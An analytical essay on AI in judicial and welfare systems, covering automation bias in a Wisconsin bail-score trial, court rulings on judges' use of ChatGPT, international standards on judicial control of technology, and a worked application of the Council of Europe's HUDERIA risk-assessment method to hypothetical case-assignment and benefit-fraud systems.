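Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's output when their own judgment or the evidence should lead them elsewhere. Judges have a particular reason to give in to it, because following the software gives them an excuse if a decision turns out badly. If a judge instead releases someone the software rated dangerous and that person commits a crime, newspapers can easily blame the judge.

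The best field evidence concerns a simple risk score that predates chatbots. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. In a trial there, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases and saw neither in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the trial as the first of its kind in the real world. Researchers assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the data.

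*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of 1,891 cases, measured how often the judge's decisions matched the recommendation. They matched in 69.9% of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation and 75.5% when the judge could. The score therefore seems to have changed about one decision in eighteen. The overall rate of release on signature bonds does not reveal this effect. It hardly moved, from 74.8% to 74.4%, because the judge became less likely to depart from the recommendation in either direction.

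The trial mainly tested whether the software made the judge better at demanding cash bail from the people who would otherwise miss court or reoffend. The analysis found no significant improvement, which makes the judge's increased agreement with the software harder to defend.

Still, the extra agreement is weak evidence of lost independence. A judge who changes a decision after learning something from a score is using evidence, as a judge does after hearing a good lawyer. Automation bias would mean following the score when it was wrong. To measure that cleanly, researchers would have to show judges faulty scores, which nobody should do with real defendants. The judge in the study also went against the recommendation in a quarter of the cases. And the result may not apply to language models, because the PSA produces a number from a short list of inputs, while a language model writes fluent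 reasons that a judge can paste into a ruling.

### Judges and chatbots

Recent experiments on language models in court mostly test the model without a judge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gave models short invented cases designed to trigger known human biases. These included the halo effect of prestige and the virtuous victim effect, in which people think better of someone's character just because that person was wronged. The models were modestly fairer than humans on some of these biases but showed a stronger virtuous victim effect. Results also varied between models and between runs of the same model, and the study concludes that the models are not ready to assist judges.

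That helps a court choose software, but it concerns the quality of the advice, not what judges do with it. Judicial independence would suffer if judges stopped thinking about their cases, even if the model were unbiased. It suffers little when a judge reads a badly biased model's answer and disagrees.

In Colombia, a mother sued a health insurer over payments charged for her autistic son's care. The judge on appeal asked ChatGPT legal questions about the right to health of children with autism and included the questions and answers in the reasons for the judgment (Corte Constitucional, 2024). In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), decided on 2 August 2024, three judges of the Constitutional Court considered whether this had violated due process.

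The court found that it had not, because ChatGPT had not replaced the judge. The appeal judge had decided the law and the facts before consulting the chatbot, and the legal grounds for the decision did not depend on its answers. The court nevertheless wanted judges to disclose when and how they use such tools, verify the output, and leave the interpretation of law and the assessment of evidence to humans. It ordered the judiciary's governing council to send the judgment to every court in the country, and the council then issued a plain-language guide to it (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024)).

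The distinction between replacing a judge and assisting one is right, but it is hard to apply. A judge who consulted ChatGPT first and found the legal grounds afterwards could write the same ruling as a judge who decided the case before consulting it. The Colombian judge was unusually candid in including the chatbot's answers in the judgment. Without them, the question might never have reached the Constitutional Court.

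In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier cases. In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of the judge's chambers, and that the ruling had gone out before the usual review. A ruling that relied just as much on AI for its reasoning but cited cases accurately would probably still stand.

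### Who should control a court's technology?

Two sets of international standards call for judges to control how courts use AI. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, submitted the report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* to the General Assembly. The report treats access to a human judge and a human lawyer as essential and calls for transparency, digital training and judicial oversight of any new technology, according to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*. Presenting it in October 2025, Satterthwaite warned states against "techno-solutionism", or buying technology for its own sake (Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025)).

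The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), a body of serving judges that advises the Council of Europe, is more favourable to technology. Its Opinion 26, *Moving forward* (2023), accepts that software can speed up proceedings and widen access to justice. But it calls for judges to be involved in buying, designing and supervising the systems, so that ministries and suppliers don't make technical choices that decide questions judges should decide by law. Neither document binds any state.

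Under "judicial control," judges are formally in charge of court software, but a minister can still influence it by appointing the court presidents who run it, as Poland shows. A court service also needs money and engineers, and in most countries the government proposes its budget. The standards would protect courts better if they required testing of the system in use by outside experts whom neither the ministry nor the court's own leadership selects.

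Judges' associations tend to give too little weight to the case for AI in courts. India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases, and a judgment that takes ten years comes too late to restrain anyone. AI transcription, translation and help with forms could bring in claimants who now give up. These uses seldom affect the judge's reasoning, although a bad translation of testimony can.

Courts can correct their own mistakes because judges are free to depart from earlier rulings, so AI that makes rulings more consistent can also make errors harder to correct. Consistency does have benefits, since people before the same court do get different results for poor reasons. A well-known 2011 study of parole hearings found that favourable rulings fell during each session and recovered after the judges ate, though critics have attributed part of the pattern to the order in which prisoners appeared.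 AI could reduce this kind of variation. But a tool trained on Dutch rulings up to 2018 would have recommended the strict approach to childcare benefits to every judge, with plenty of precedent to support it, and a warning system like China's would have flagged the first judge to depart from it.

The case for AI in courts is strongest for tools that save time before and after the decision, and weakest for tools that suggest what the decision should be. A court that still wants the second kind could draw on the Colombian reasoning and have judges record a short provisional view before the software displays its answer. This would take a few minutes per case, and some judges would treat it as a formality. Over several thousand cases, though, comparing the provisional views with the final rulings would show how much the tool was influencing judges. The Dane County researchers could estimate this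 only by withholding the score in randomly chosen cases.

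## How does HUDERIA assess these harms, and what does it miss?

Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for how severe and how likely a harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also provide for testing before first use and for considering the views of people whose rights are at stake.

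The duty to assess risks is firmer than the duty to deal with them. Under paragraph 3, a state need only "seek to ensure" that it adequately addresses the harm AI systems cause. Under paragraph 4, states must assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government that considers no use incompatible has no duty to assess the need for a ban.

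States can also choose how to assess. The Explanatory Report accepts risk categories set by law, assessments by the organisations that build or use the systems, or a mixture of the two. A state may limit those organisations' assessments to certain types of system. The report lists independent auditors and public reporting only as options, so a ministry could assess its own system without telling parliament the result.

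### A voluntary and unfinished method

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for such assessments. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as guidance without legal effect, which states may adapt, use in part or ignore. It is expressly not an aid to interpreting the treaty. The preface to the newer part adds that HUDERIA sets no minimum standards and is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". A litigant therefore could not argue that a government broke the treaty by skipping a HUDERIA step.

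The Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA's general methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) promised detailed supporting resources for 2025. The first set covers COBRA, the context-based risk analysis that is the first step in the process. The Council of Europe says this set was approved on 25 February 2026, but the formal decision, its *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note of" the resources.

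The rest was still in preparation when a successor committee met in April 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the committee sent the draft on consulting stakeholders back for revision and asked for a text on roles and responsibilities for its October meeting. It postponed the templates for documenting an assessment and assigned the procurement guidelines to a working group. Procurement matters a good deal for courts and ministries because they often buy their software.

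Several organisations told the committee that they use HUDERIA or draw on it, but the meeting report includes no results from them. Published assessments of real court or benefits systems would be the best evidence of whether the method changes decisions. An invented case can at least show what the method would identify.

### Assigning cases to judges

Suppose a justice ministry wants to reduce a backlog by using an AI system to assign cases to judges. The system would learn from past cases how long each judge takes on each kind of dispute, then send every new case to the judge likely to finish it soonest. The ministry has an interest in the outcomes, because many of the cases are appeals against government decisions. Unlike Poland's random draw, this system would clearly count as AI under the treaty.

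The first of COBRA's four steps is preliminary scoping, in which the team records the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects and the degree of human involvement. The team should also find out who sets the model's target and who can change an assignment, including whether ministry staff can do both.

The team then looks for risk factors, which are features of the system or its setting that make harm more likely. Resources A, B and C contain 34 numbered items to help, covering the system's application, design and deployment. One item concerns motives for misusing the system, including political motives. Another concerns how directly a system makes decisions, and this system makes them outright.

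An item on hidden proxies needs the most attention here. Suppose one judge dismisses 80% of appeals against the government and takes 20 days over each, while a colleague dismisses 50% and takes 40 days. The colleague is slower because allowing an appeal requires longer reasons. If each judge hears half of 10,000 appeals, 6,500 fail. If the model sends three-quarters of them to the faster judge, 7,250 fail, so another 750 people lose even though nobody designed the model to favour the government.

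The third step is to map the possible harms. Resource F lists sectors and matches each with some of the 17 areas of concern that Resource E describes. Row 3(b), on the organisation of the judiciary, explicitly includes the assignment of cases to particular judges. It refers the team to area 3 (justice) and area 17 (rule of law), among others. Row 4(b), on political institutions, refers the team to the same two areas and mentions judicial independence and the judiciary's role in the balance of powers.

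Area 3 lists the erosion of judicial independence as an example of risk. Area 17 covers the separation of powers and oversight of the executive. A team that reads either row properly would be unlikely to miss the main problem with the ministry's plan.

### Rating the harm

HUDERIA rates each possible harm on four variables, the first three of which make up its severity. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects and for how long, with attention to vulnerable groups. Reversibility is how far those affected can return to their earlier situation. The fourth variable, probability, is how likely the harm is to happen.

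For human rights, the Council of Europe suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and small harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests considering "high scope and long-lasting effects" on people, institutions and society. This advice suits case assignment, because a government that can influence which judges hear cases for ten years has weakened courts across the country, even though a litigant who gets one competent judge instead of another may notice nothing.

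HUDERIA prescribes no formula for combining the ratings, and the choice can decide which risk gets attention. Suppose the ministry rates each variable from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst, then multiplies average severity by probability:

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Irreversibility | Average severity | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials steer sensitive cases to friendly judges | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
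| Bad predictions delay ordinary cases | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Under this method, ordinary delay counts as more than twice as important as political manipulation. If the ministry instead fully assessed every harm that scored 4 for scope or irreversibility, manipulation would rank first. The ministry can choose either approach, which is hard to reconcile with the Explanatory Report, where the Council of Europe describes Article 16 as a step towards a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria".

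The European Commission's method for EU-funded AI researchers is somewhat more prescriptive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot offset a high risk to a fair trial.

Probability is the least reliable of the four variables when the danger is deliberate abuse. The ministry can estimate how often its model will misjudge the length of a case by testing it on old cases, but it has no comparable data on whether a future minister will interfere. Its staff also have a reason to rate the probability low, since a higher rating would mean putting in writing that their own employer might interfere. Where the assessor would also be the likely abuser, it would be safer to assume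 that someone will misuse the power and ask how much damage they could do.

### Whether to build it at all

COBRA's last step is triage, which determines how much further assessment a system needs. The process can end here for harmless systems and for those the organisation decides to abandon. To help organisations decide whether to abandon a system, the Council of Europe provides six "zero questions". They cover whether AI suits the problem better than existing methods, whether the system will meet the organisation's needs, whether its effects will be fair across groups, whether the data are good enough, whether there are enough people and money to control the risks, and how someone might misuse the system.

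The first zero question could end the ministry's project. An ordinary program can draw a judge at random from those with the right specialism and the lightest workload. If that would shorten the backlog nearly as much as the AI would, the AI adds a serious risk for little gain. Teams seldom welcome this question after months of work on a system, so they should answer it before signing a contract.

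HUDERIA leaves it to the organisation to decide which answers are bad enough to stop. For this system, a reasonable division would be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Ministry staff can choose or change the judge in a particular case | Stop, unless an independent judicial body takes over the power |
| Nobody can reconstruct why a case went to a particular judge | Stop, because neither litigants nor a higher court could check the assignment |
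| A simple draw would work about as well | Stop, and use the draw |
| The model favours judges who dismiss appeals quickly | Change what it optimises, then test it again before use |
| The assignment rules are secret | Publish them, and announce changes before they take effect |
| Courts must sometimes reassign cases because of illness or a conflict of interest | Allow it for listed reasons, and log who did it, when and why |

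Resource B lists traceability and auditability among the features to build into a system that makes important decisions, which supports the logs. But HUDERIA mentions neither judicial control of case assignment nor published assignment rules. A team would have to take those from elsewhere, such as the European judges' opinion that calls for judges to help design and supervise court technology.

### Consulting people and planning safeguards

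If the ministry goes ahead, the second element is stakeholder engagement, which is optional. The team identifies who should take part, considers how its own position might limit its view, sets objectives, chooses a method and holds the consultation. Judges could explain how court presidents already move cases around. Lawyers who sue the government could point out that their clients have no way to challenge an assignment.

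The team's reflection on its own position could be useful. Most of the suggested questions are about personal background, such as education and social status, but some are about the institution people work for. This team works for a ministry that benefits when certain judges hear certain cases, and its members should record that.

The third element, the risk and impact assessment, repeats the earlier analysis in more depth. The team works out how each harm could come about, then rates the four variables again using what it learned from the consultation. For manipulation, it would trace how a minister's wish could lead to a changed setting and find out who would notice. An official might lower one judge's capacity from 100 cases to 60 just before a batch of politically sensitive appeals arrives. The log would record this as a routine workload adjustment, so an auditor would need to compare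 the timing of changes with the cases that followed.

The fourth element is a mitigation plan. HUDERIA ranks four options, from best to worst: avoiding a harm, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position, and compensating them. Giving a judicial council sole control of the settings would avoid much of the danger, and logs and audits would reduce what remained. Restoration might mean rehearing cases that went to the wrong judge, which could be slow and disruptive if thousands of judgments were already final. Compensation would help little, because paying litigants does not restore a court's independence.

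The plan should assign responsibilities and set dates for review. The Council of Europe recommends reassessing a system when its design or its political and legal setting changes. For this system, both a new software version and a law giving the minister more power over court presidents should trigger a review. However, the organisation sets its own triggers, and a government that has just gained such a power has little reason to make it a trigger.

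### Scoring benefit claimants

A team assessing a system that scores benefit claimants for fraud would most obviously start with row 1(b) of Resource F, on family life and social care, which covers "access to and provision of public benefits". The row leads to areas including privacy, discrimination, property, social security and children. These are good choices, and a team that took them seriously would probably have objected to the use of nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model.

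But row 1(b) lists neither area 3 nor area 17. The team could test for bias, protect claimants' data and have an official check each high score without asking whether courts can still supervise the agency. It would have no prompt to find out whether decision letters give reasons, or whether the agency applies a tribunal's ruling to other claimants with the same problem, which Australia's welfare department failed to do.

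The omission looks like an oversight. According to Area 3's description, public authorities decide many matters first and people reach the courts only later, which is how benefits decisions work. Row 1(c), on migration, lists both missing areas, and a benefits office can sideline the courts in much the same way as an asylum office. Row 4(b) includes the "delegation of the legislative function", which fits an agency that writes its own eligibility threshold into code, but that row is listed under democratic processes, where few people designing a fraud model would look.

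The Council of Europe calls the lists illustrative and non-exhaustive, so a team is free to add areas. Item A.3.1 of the risk factors, on how widely a system will affect people, refers to area 17 and gives a national system for deciding benefit eligibility as an example. A careful team would probably notice the reference to area 17, but a hurried one is more likely to copy the areas from the row that matches its project. Adding two numbers to row 1(b) would therefore be an easy improvement.

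### Who does the assessing

Critics predicted some of these problems before the method existed. *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* (about 2021), by the research and advocacy groups Data & Society and European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported the idea of HUDERIA but warned that organisations could use assessments to justify what they already planned to do. The groups argued that harm would go unchecked if those who build and use AI decided how to evaluate it. They wanted accountability, meaning that an organisation must explain itself to an outside body that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences.

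The finished method meets some of their demands. The groups wanted assessments before, during and after deployment, and HUDERIA includes repeated reviews. They also wanted affected communities to take part, and HUDERIA encourages this but doesn't require it. It has no outside body of the kind they described. It leaves the choice of assessment method to "the authorities or, where applicable, the AI project teams responsible for the system".

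Self-assessment has some value because the ministry's engineers know better than any outsider which settings could steer a case, and they can change the design early, when changes are easier. An official who has recorded a risk also finds it harder to deny knowing about it later. But someone outside the ministry needs to read the record. A state could require ministries to send their assessments to parliament, the courts or the independent oversight body that Article 26 of the treaty requires, and let that body block a system until it receives satisfactory answers.

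### People, institutions and other systems

HUDERIA grew out of methods for assessing harm to people, and most of its questions are still about people. None of the 34 items in Resources A to C mentions a court, a judge or a parliament, though several refer more generally to democracy and the rule of law. The definition of reversibility has the same bias, because it is based on whether affected persons can return to their previous situation. It does not fit a parliament's loss of oversight, and no claimant could describe that loss in a consultation.

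Focusing on individuals still helps institutions somewhat. When a claimant receives reasons for a decision and can appeal it, a court has a chance to check the executive. The gap in HUDERIA's assessment is widest when nobody suffers a visible loss, such as when a ministry has gained a power but not yet used it.

Assessing one system at a time can also hide a gradual shift of power. Suppose the justice ministry introduces the assignment system one year, a tool that drafts judgments the next, and software that ranks judges for promotion the year after. Each might pass its own assessment with safeguards, but together they would let the ministry influence which judge hears a case, what the first draft of the judgment concludes, and whether the judge's career suffers for changing it.

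In HUDERIA's questions on scope, the Council of Europe asks project teams to consider cumulative effects and systems used together for similar purposes. But a team may not know what other departments are planning, and it cannot stop them. A central register of government AI systems would help, as would a yearly review by a parliamentary committee of all the AI systems a ministry runs. Article 16 allows for this because states may assess whole categories of systems as well as single projects.

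### The EU's binding rules

The EU AI Act sets legal duties for the use of some systems on which HUDERIA only gives advice. Its high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Public bodies must assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before first using them and notify a regulator of the results. According to Rijo, amendments made in 2026 delayed the start of these checks from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

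The Act may not cover the hypothetical case-assignment system. Its entry on courts concerns legal reasoning, and its preamble excludes purely administrative tasks that do not affect justice in individual cases. A litigant could argue that the choice of judge does affect individual cases, but the ministry would have the easier argument. HUDERIA explicitly mentions case assignment, but it is not binding.

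The Act's rights assessment shares two of HUDERIA's main weaknesses. It concentrates on harm to people and groups, and the body that uses the system carries it out, although that body reports the result to a regulator. The Council of Europe designed HUDERIA to be compatible with the EU assessment, so a public body could do both at once and add areas 3 and 17 to the compulsory part.
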